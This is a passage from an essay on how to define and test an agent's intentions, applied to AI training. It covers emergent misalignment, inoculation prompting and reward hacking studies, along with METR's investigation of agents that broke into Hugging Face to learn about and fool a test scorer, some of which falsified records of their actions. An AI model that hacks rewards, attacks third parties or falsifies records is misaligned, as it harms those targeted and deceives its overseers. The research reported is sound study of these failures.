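| Loss of the car | 0 |
| Insurance payment | 10 |
| Payment and loss of the car | 10 |

If Bob were guaranteed the payment either way, he would rather not burn the garage, so he intends to get the payment. If only the loss of the car were guaranteed, he would still rather burn the garage, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knows he will.

In the last row, guaranteeing both outcomes also makes it better not to burn the garage, but the car contributes nothing to this. Ward and colleagues therefore add the condition that no smaller set of outcomes would be enough. The payment is enough by itself, so the set that includes the car doesn't count.

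The definition allows for sets of outcomes because people often act for several reasons at once. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her taxes. Each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5, so no single benefit would be enough to make her give, but all three together yield 7. If she were guaranteed one benefit whether or not she gave, she would still give, because keeping the money would yield only 4. If she were guaranteed any two, she would keep the money, because that would yield 8. Each pair is therefore a smallest set sufficient to stop her giving, and Alice intends all three benefits because each belongs to such a pair. The charity also sends her a newsletter she doesn't care about, which she doesn't intend because it belongs to no such set.

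The definition also counts the means to a goal as intended. Suppose Bob's cost of 2 is the loss of the garage, and the insurer will pay however the fire starts. If lightning were certain to burn the garage down, he would get 8 without doing anything, which is as good as burning it himself. So he intends both the fire and the payout. Similarly, a robot that fetches coffee might intend to get the beans and to stop anyone from switching it off before it has finished.

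Finally, Ward and colleagues define intention relative to particular circumstances. For example, a spy might signal the position of a minefield so that enemy submarines will sail into it. If the signal fails and a submarine goes there by chance, the spy wanted this outcome but did not cause it. The full definition therefore counts only the circumstances in which the signal changes whether a submarine enters the minefield. More generally, they prove that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision is a cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

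### The choice of variables and alternatives

Ward and colleagues adapted their definition from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), whose *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* asks whether an agent would still act if certain variables were fixed at the values the action would give them. In that paper, the value of a variable that the agent intends is the best one it considers possible. Ward and colleagues object that the agent may have no influence over the best outcome. In their example, a program recommends films to keep someone watching. The best result for the program is that the viewer falls asleep with the film running, which it can't bring about. Under the earlier definition, the program intends only this result, and not the watching that its recommendations cause.

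Under both definitions, what an agent intends depends on which alternatives we compare its action with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Another job would have paid the same and pleased his parents. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is the other job, he intends only to impress her. This dependence seems harmless, because "Why did you take a job?" and "Why did you take that job?" are different questions.

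The intentions a model attributes to an agent can also depend on the choice of variables. In a version of the trolley problem, an agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man, and his body stops it before it reaches five other people. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, the agent intends the trolley to hit him but doesn't intend him to die. If one variable covers both, the agent intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model, and suggest that a single variable is appropriate if the agent can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. But a court that treats killing as worse when death is the chosen means would not want its verdict to depend on the choice of variables.

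The definitions also don't meet Davidson's challenge. Suppose Larry values a haircut and a cream soda at 4 each, and the walk to get them lowers his utility by 1. Going gives him 7. Staying home would give him 4 if either the haircut or the soda were guaranteed, and 8 if both were, so he would stay only if both were guaranteed. On Ward and colleagues' definition, he therefore intends to get both. But in Davidson's kind of case, Larry has both desires and goes only because of the haircut. We can get the right answer by leaving the soda out of his utility function, but only if we already know which desire moved him.

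*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) applies the same distinction to language models that produce deceptive text. It holds that a model has agency only if an objective of its own causally organises its behaviour. An objective that merely makes sense of the behaviour is not enough. The same deceptive output is compatible with an objective that comes entirely from outside the model, and the paper's experiments don't settle whether the objective is the model's own. However, this requirement may combine the question of where an objective came from with the question of whether it now moves the agent. People get many of their aims from parents and employers, and the man at the pump got his from a conspirator, but such aims can still move the people who have them.

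### Testing intentions by changing the outcome

We know Bob's utilities because we made them up. For real agents, Ward and colleagues give a behavioural version of the definition that does not require knowing the utility function. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller set of guaranteed outcomes would have changed the policy, the agent intended that outcome. Teleologists use counterfactuals in a similar way to find out why Mary eats asparagus.

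They prove that the behavioural and original definitions agree if the agent chooses the best policy whatever the observer changes, and gives up its actual policy whenever the alternative is equally good. The observer must also share the agent's causal model of the situation. These conditions supply the knowledge of the planner that Armstrong and Mindermann showed an observer can't get from behaviour. If Bob is so fond of routine that he burns the garage even after the insurer has paid, the test will wrongly indicate that he wasn't after the money.

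Ward and colleagues illustrate the test with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs right to collect a coin, normally at the far end. Earlier researchers had trained one agent with the coin always there. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed its route when the coin moved. On the behavioural definition, this agent intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues admit they could not check every smaller set of outcomes.

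Ward and colleagues also tried the test on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. They instructed it to get a user to say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already said "banana", but kept hinting if the user said "apple". In another exchange, a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to attempt treatment. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, provided the user wasn't allergic to it. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

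These early demonstrations are single exchanges, and one gives a strange result. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it did. When he added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Guaranteeing the user's knowledge changed GPT-4's behaviour, so on a simple reading of the definition, it had intended to teach him to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues consider two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, in which case it had no such intention and the test gives the wrong result. Or it may have understood the text from the start, and the mention of C-4 may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, they think the intention may have been real.

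On either explanation, the extra sentence not only guaranteed an outcome but also changed what GPT-4 took the text to be or how it weighed its aims. When we imagine guaranteeing Bob's insurance payment, we hold all his other beliefs and desires fixed, but nobody can do that by adding a sentence to a conversation. Another difference is that Bob would stop because he had nothing left to gain from the fire, whereas GPT-4 does not seem to have refused because the user no longer needed to learn. The behavioural definition requires only that the policy change. To get the right result, we would have to add that it changes because the agent already has what it wanted, and this "because" is as hard to establish as the one in Davidson's challenge.

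*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the Functional Intentionality Test, which Chiappetta and Mahari derived from American case law and philosophy. The test scores a system on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. For purpose, a system scores 0 if it only reacts, 1 if it can restate a goal but is easy to redirect, and 2 if it keeps a goal within a single context. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) bases a formal definition of intention on Bratman's planning theory but leaves out beliefs and other states of mind. It reports that a well-known textbook calls the search for such a definition "the road to hell". A test of stability could show that an agent has settled on something, but it may not reveal the agent's motive, since the man who pumps to kill may be as steady as the man who pumps for wages.

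### Starting from a decision

In Davidson's example, a climber's hand opens because the thought of dropping his partner unnerves him. This is a problem for causal accounts of action. The formal definitions might seem to avoid it, since they depend on the value of an agent's options and not on how a desire produces a movement.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that the climber didn't intend to let go, because he had no alternative by the time his hand opened. On their definition, someone intends an action only if he has at least one alternative and expects no alternative to be better.

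This verdict is correct, but it depends on the modeller specifying whether the opening of the climber's hand is a choice. Suppose another modeller gives the climber two options, holding on and letting go, and assigns letting go the higher utility because it would rid him of the weight and the danger. By the same definition, he now intends to let go. His desires, his beliefs and the movement of his hand are the same in both models. The models differ only in whether they treat the opening of his hand as a choice, and an account of deviant causal chains was supposed to explain whether it is one.

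Formal treatments of Chisholm's nephew have a similar gap. The nephew wants to kill his uncle, but loses control of his car and happens to run him over. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say this isn't intentional because he didn't expect the pedestrian to be his uncle and would have preferred not to hit anyone. Ward and colleagues give much the same explanation. But suppose he recognises his uncle at the roadside, and the sight makes him lose control. His beliefs are now accurate and the result is what he wants, yet he still doesn't run his uncle over intentionally. His beliefs no longer explain why, so the modeller again has to say that he had no choice.

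The gunman whose shot misses and stampedes the wild pigs does make a decision. Ward and colleagues can say that he didn't intentionally cause death by trampling, because his model of the world contained no pigs. But suppose he had considered a stampede remotely possible, and firing had no downside for him. Death by trampling would then be one of the circumstances in which firing gets him what he wants, so their definition would count it as intended, along with death by a bullet, even though many people would still call it a fluke.

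A defender of the definition could try to explain what counts as a decision. Ward and colleagues mention a proposal that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if the environment changed in relevant ways, and the climber's trembling hand would not adapt. This proposal is close to the sensitivity that Bishop and Peacocke require, and it raises the same question of how much sensitivity is enough. The definition therefore assumes the difference between acting and merely moving. This criticism is limited because Ward and colleagues distinguish the intention with which someone acts from intentional action, and set out to define only the former.

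### Dennett's intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected the assumption we have made so far, that the agent has a goal which the observer has to find. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), he held that we are justified in ascribing goals and other mental states to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires is called taking the intentional stance. In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce, and this description helps us to anticipate what bears will do as the climate changes. On Dennett's view, having a goal just is being predictable in this way, so there is no further hidden state for the observer to find.

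MacDermott and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese either to its left or to its right. To test the hypothesis that the mouse is trying to get the cheese, they work out the most random behaviour that would achieve each level of success, then see which of these predicts the mouse's moves best. They score a prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did, and subtract the score for guessing at random. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction scores −0.50 and guessing scores −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. The measure is also 0 for any outcome that the agent can't affect.

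A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the measure captures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident, and that anyone who prefers can give this mouse a negative score. So the basic number measures how much the cheese matters to the mouse's movements, but not whether the mouse wants it.

A low score might also reflect a lack of ability. A mouse with no sense of smell may want the cheese and still wander at random. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that Everitt and colleagues addressed this in 2025 by measuring goal-directedness relative to what a system can do. They found that in language models, goal-directedness differs from performance and carries over from one task to another.

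*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a system's inner workings. It proposes studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. The observer does choose which hypothesis to test, since she has to think of the cheese before she can test whether the mouse is after it. But the mouse's movements then determine how well that hypothesis scores.

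Dennett's view allows a different interpretation of Armstrong and Mindermann's result. If maximising R and minimising −R lead to the same behaviour in every possible situation, Dennett can say that they are the same motive. He doesn't have to discover that the man at the pump is rational, because taking the intentional stance includes treating the man as rational. Dennett can still distinguish the man who pumps to kill from the man who pumps for wages, since they would behave differently if the household switched to bottled water.

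The difference between Dennett and the causalists is clearest for a machine that only stores a response to every situation. Suppose engineers copied Larry's whole policy into such a machine, so that it went to the barber whenever he would have. This machine is the planner that contains the policy and ignores the reward function. We could predict its behaviour well by supposing that it wanted a haircut, so on Dennett's view it would want one. A causalist would find no state in the machine that played the role of Larry's desire, because it contains only a long list of situations and responses.

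## Training AI systems on the same behaviour for different reasons

A language model that agrees with users when they are right may be following the mathematics or flattering the user. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on exchanges in which the user always proposed a correct solution to an arithmetic problem. Every response praised the user, confirmed the solution and then worked through the problem. Either an honest tutor or a flatterer could have written these responses. After this training, the model also tended to agree with users whose solutions were wrong.

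Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on chosen examples, makes the example responses more probable. Reinforcement learning does the same for outputs that earn a high reward. Neither procedure measures a motive, so a trainer who looks only at outputs, like Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, can't infer a goal from behaviour alone. But she can also train two copies of a model on the same outputs, make a different reason for those outputs apparent to each copy, and compare what the copies do afterwards.

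### Insecure code for a class

Jan Betley and colleagues ran an experiment of this sort in 2025. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned models on responses containing code with security vulnerabilities. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

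The researchers also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Neither dataset produced the broad misbehaviour. The effect of training on insecure code therefore depends on context. One possible explanation is that the models learned from the motive behind the code.

Requesting flawed code for teaching changes more than the motive for writing it. Code with a hidden flaw deceives a programmer who asked for working code, but the same code gives a teacher what she wanted if she asked for a flawed example to show her class. Ross would probably say that the two responses do different things to the user, whatever their motives. The models may have learned from this difference between harming a user and helping one.

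The example responses also came from a dataset, not from the model in training, so the model had no motive for writing them. In this experiment, "reason" means whatever reason the conversation makes apparent.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Two groups of researchers used the effect of context to develop a technique that both called inoculation prompting. During training, they add an instruction that asks for the behaviour they don't want the model to learn, and they remove the instruction afterwards. The groups' separate papers share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. In one of them, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested the technique on harmless habits. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, with every answer in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally a model would learn both habits. When each example came with the instruction "You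 always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though often still in capitals.

Tan and colleagues attribute this to the instruction making the Spanish less surprising to the model. Fine-tuning raises the model's score for each word of an example, with a push proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. If an instruction to write in Spanish raises a Spanish word's probability from 0.01 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.1. The instruction doesn't mention capital letters, so they remain surprising and the model still learns to use them.

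Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers first taught a smaller model to answer in Spanish when told it was Bob and in capitals when told it was Alice. They then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capitals. "You are Bob" worked about as well against Spanish as an instruction that mentioned Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals, and the researchers don't know why.

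They also tested the technique on emergent misalignment, using three datasets that cause it. One contained insecure code, another reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the task. The third contained only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. For all three, training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broad misbehaviour afterwards. The models still kept the narrow habit they were trained on, such as writing insecure code.

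Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction "explains away" the malice a model would otherwise infer from the data. Similarly, if we learn that a man shouted insults because he was reading a part in a play, we stop treating the insults as evidence of his character.

An instruction telling the model that its code often had subtle errors reduced the misbehaviour, but a placebo with very similar wording and no mention of errors did not. The difference between the training and testing prompts therefore doesn't by itself explain the results.

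Wichers and colleagues ran the same kind of control with reward hacking. They trained a model on programming solutions that were all hacks, written only to pass one visible test. When the training instructions asked for such hacks, the trained model wrote more correct programs and fewer hacks than a model trained without those instructions. With two of the four instructions requesting hacks, the model did better than before training. Four instructions unrelated to hacking worked much less well.

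They also found that the instructions that most strongly produced a behaviour before training were usually the best at preventing it afterwards. In four of the five cases they tested, the correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, the programming experiment just described, no instruction produced any hacking before training, yet some prevented it well. This is some evidence against the explanation by surprise, though an instruction could make hacks less surprising without making the model write any.

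Both papers cover only fine-tuning, but related results exist for reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues cite work by Ariana Azarbal and others in which such prompts made models exploit badly specified tasks less. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) reports that presenting an exploit as permitted changed how models generalised from learning it.

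These experiments show that a model learns different things from the same response depending on how well the context already accounts for it. A motive can account for a response, but so can an instruction about language, so the results are not direct evidence that training shapes motives. The technique works on Spanish and capital letters, and nobody thinks that answering in Spanish is a motive. Wichers and colleagues also used it on a model that had learned to rate restaurant reviews more highly if they mentioned ambience, which is a shortcut rather than an aim.

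### Right answers and reasoning about cheating

Many of the experiments so far trained models on bad responses, such as insecure code or programs written to pass a single test. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) asked whether a model could learn to cheat from examples whose final answers were all honest.

They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass all the tests only by treating the wrong case specially, which counted as a hack. The experiment went as follows:

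1. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if that required special treatment of the wrong ones. It hacked 28 per cent of the time.
2. They kept only responses that did not hack, using another model as a judge and then checking by hand. This left 146 examples.
3. They removed the instruction that encouraged hacking and fine-tuned the model on these honest examples.

Afterwards the model hacked more than before on new problems of the same type. When the researchers left the instruction in place during training, the same honest examples made it hack less.

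The examples included the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. In one, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model wrote that it could work around the incorrect test but would implement the correct logic first, and its program was correct. Half of the examples mentioned test cases, and 32 per cent stated an intention to pass the tests. With the instruction removed, nothing in the prompt explained this focus on tests, so the model had more to learn from it, which is roughly the reverse of inoculation.

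As a comparison, suppose an apprentice to Kant's honest shopkeeper hears him wonder aloud whether he could overcharge a child, then sees him charge the fair price. If the apprentice copies everything he hears and sees, he will learn to wonder about overcharging, and one day he may overcharge someone.

The examples might have carried a hidden trace of the model that wrote them, so the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked a lot, hacked less. But every model hacked more than it did after ordinary training that kept the instruction, so a trace that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up can't be the whole explanation.

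The study's title is slightly misleading because the labels were perfect only for the final programs. The model also learned to produce the written reasoning, which nobody had filtered. That reasoning was part of the output, so this is not a case of identical outputs with different motives. Several readers proposed training on the programs alone, and Azarbal agreed that this test would be valuable. If the extra hacking disappeared, the model would have learned it from sentences about cheating, not from anything hidden behind the programs. The researchers confirmed the effect only on this task and a multiple-choice version of it.

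### Bad behaviour that comes back

Tan and colleagues found that some instructions about writing code could still bring out broad misbehaviour in their inoculated models, even though the instructions did not ask for it. If an instruction during training had really explained the malice away, the models should have behaved well in any ordinary conversation. Models trained on Betley's educational examples had seemed harmless, but Tan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in them and suggest that the educational request had itself worked as an inoculation.

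In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) confirm that inoculation helps, but sometimes only partly. They studied models that identified themselves as Hitler after training. These models gave misaligned answers 11 per cent of the time without inoculation and 6 per cent of the time with one inoculation prompt. Another prompt told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known person of the twentieth century might.

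| Training and test conditions | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| No inoculation | 11% |
| Second inoculation prompt, no instruction at test | 2% |
| Second inoculation prompt, some instructions at test | up to 13% |

Models trained with the second prompt never called themselves Hitler when tested without instructions, but they did so in 90 per cent of responses when the test included that prompt. This is hardly surprising, since the prompt is a request for a well-known person. With the first prompt, an instruction to adopt a helpful, honest and harmless character significantly increased misaligned answers, which is more troubling.

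A related technique has the same weakness. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies inoculation at an earlier stage of training and marks the unsafe material with an invented word for a kind of quarantine. Every later prompt that contained the word raised misalignment. Prompts that negated it, saying in effect that the model was not in quarantine, often did too, though the size of the effect varied widely between training runs. Training seems to have linked the behaviour to the word more than to the meaning of the sentence.

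*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) examined which prompts bring the behaviour back. It compared the activity each prompt produces inside a model, just before the model responds, with the activity produced by the original inoculation prompt. The more similar the two were, the more strongly the prompt revived the behaviour. Similarity in activity predicted the effect better than similarity in wording. This might explain why an instruction that means the opposite of the inoculation prompt can have the same effect, if the model represents both in a similar way. But the correlation doesn't establish that the shared activity causes the misbehaviour.

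None of this proves that the models lack motives. If a man is cruel only around his brothers, his cruelty is still real. But if he became cruel whenever he heard the word "brother", even in "your brother isn't here", we would doubt that we had understood him when we called him cruel.

### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

Outside the laboratory, investigators usually have to start from what a system has already done. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand the test's automatic scorer rather than to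 steal the answers.

The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents sent one another, and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did. These records included the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a task.

Part of the argument is that the agents would have gained nothing by stealing the secret strings of characters they had to submit to pass. Within hours of starting to communicate, they had worked out how to generate these strings for any task. But they wrote that the scorer would also check whether they had found the string in the intended way, and many were confident that their own task could not be done that way. Information about the scorer might have helped them get past this check. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents were acting on a false belief, like Erin, who left because she wrongly thought the meeting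 was over.

METR also used AI agents to classify the reasons in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
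| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts alone don't show which reason was the main one, because nearly all the agents mentioned the scorer and nearly all also mentioned solutions or earlier attempts. Davidson's challenge is to say which of an agent's reasons it acted on. Records of earlier attempts might also have been useful for what they revealed about the scorer. What the agents already had is better evidence for METR's conclusion, at least for the secret strings.

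Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. One agent with much of its budget left agreed to end its run for an experiment, after writing that its own utility might already be near zero. Another agent removed a device for observing the scorer because it judged the risk to its own task too great. A wish to pass one's own test explains removing the device better than it explains agreeing to end the run. One OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they followed one another's requests.

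METR describes serious weaknesses in the evidence at length. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did most of the analysis, was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. A chain of thought may also give the wrong reason for an agent's action, as people's explanations of their choices sometimes do. The agents were very interested in falsifying records of their actions but apparently not in falsifying their chains of thought, which makes deliberate deception there less likely but doesn't rule out honest mistakes.

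The investigators could not run new tests on the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, and how training had produced the behaviour was outside their remit. Readers discussing the report on the forum LessWrong, in *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, complained about both restrictions. Some blamed the test, in which an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs could not be attacked in the intended way. This explanation is compatible with METR's, since an impossible task may have given the agents a motive to cheat.

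According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones and how training and deployment produced them. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that even worrying behaviour often has an innocent explanation. A model that deletes important material may be working against its users, but it may also have misunderstood them or received conflicting instructions. The institute therefore systematically varies a model's environment to see what affects its behaviour.

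Researchers could give the Hugging Face agents the scorer's source code at the start. If the agents wanted to understand the scorer, most should then no longer try to attack anyone to get it. In another run, researchers could supply working solutions but no information about the scorer. If the agents mainly wanted to help one another, an agent that found the others had already passed should stop, even if its own task remained unsolved. Giving every agent a task it could complete would show how much the impossible tasks contributed.

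No single run would be decisive. An agent with a backup reason might continue even without its main reason, like the shopper who would have gone for yogurt if there had been no discount on avocados. Source code in a prompt might also suggest new ways of cheating, just as mentioning C-4 to GPT-4 did more than guarantee an outcome. Several changes would be much more convincing than one if they all pointed to the same motive.

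### What "motive" means for a trained system

These results can be read as showing that trained systems have motives and that training shapes them. Alex Turner, who supervised the study of honest answers, thinks it supports his view that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. He argues that the model training produces depends on why the model made a choice as well as on what it chose. His view is close to causalism, except that a computation takes the role causalism gives to a desire.

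Another reader of the study distinguished two claims that Turner's view combines. The first is that if a model reaches a right answer through a certain line of written reasoning, training on that text will make the reasoning more common. The second is that training will also strengthen the computation that produced the text. This doesn't follow from the first, because a different computation might produce the same words more easily. The study supports the first claim, but Turner's view depends on the second, which the reader thought likely to be true to a large extent but less certain.

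On the other reading, "motive" only summarises how behaviour carries over from one context to another. Calling a model malicious after training on insecure code means predicting that it will also give harmful answers about other subjects. Ryle explained vanity in much this way, and Dennett's intentional stance requires only successful prediction. The success of inoculation with Spanish fits this reading well, as does inoculation's sensitivity to wording. Wichers and colleagues found that telling the flattering model to "respond" as if the user's solution were correct worked much less well than telling it to "behave" as if it were. It is hard to see what difference in motive that could reflect.

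The two readings lead to different expectations about the inside of a model. If malice is a state that causes harmful answers, researchers should be able to find a state that is active across many kinds of harmful answer, and weakening it should reduce them all. If they found only separate habits that happened to appear together, "malice" would still be a useful summary, but a causalist could not point to a single motive. The similarity between hidden states is a reason to look for a common cause, but to confirm one, researchers would have to change such a state and observe what happened.

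The word "motive" may also fit some systems better than others. Anscombe would ask an agent why it was doing each thing, and the Hugging Face agents' messages contain a series of answers like the one the man at the pump could give. The agents wanted access in order to learn about the scorer, so that they could fool it and pass. A model trained on insecure code doesn't seem to give its toxic answers for the sake of anything, so it has no such series. If it has a motive, it is more like the ones Anscombe called interpretative, which present an action in a certain light without naming an aim.
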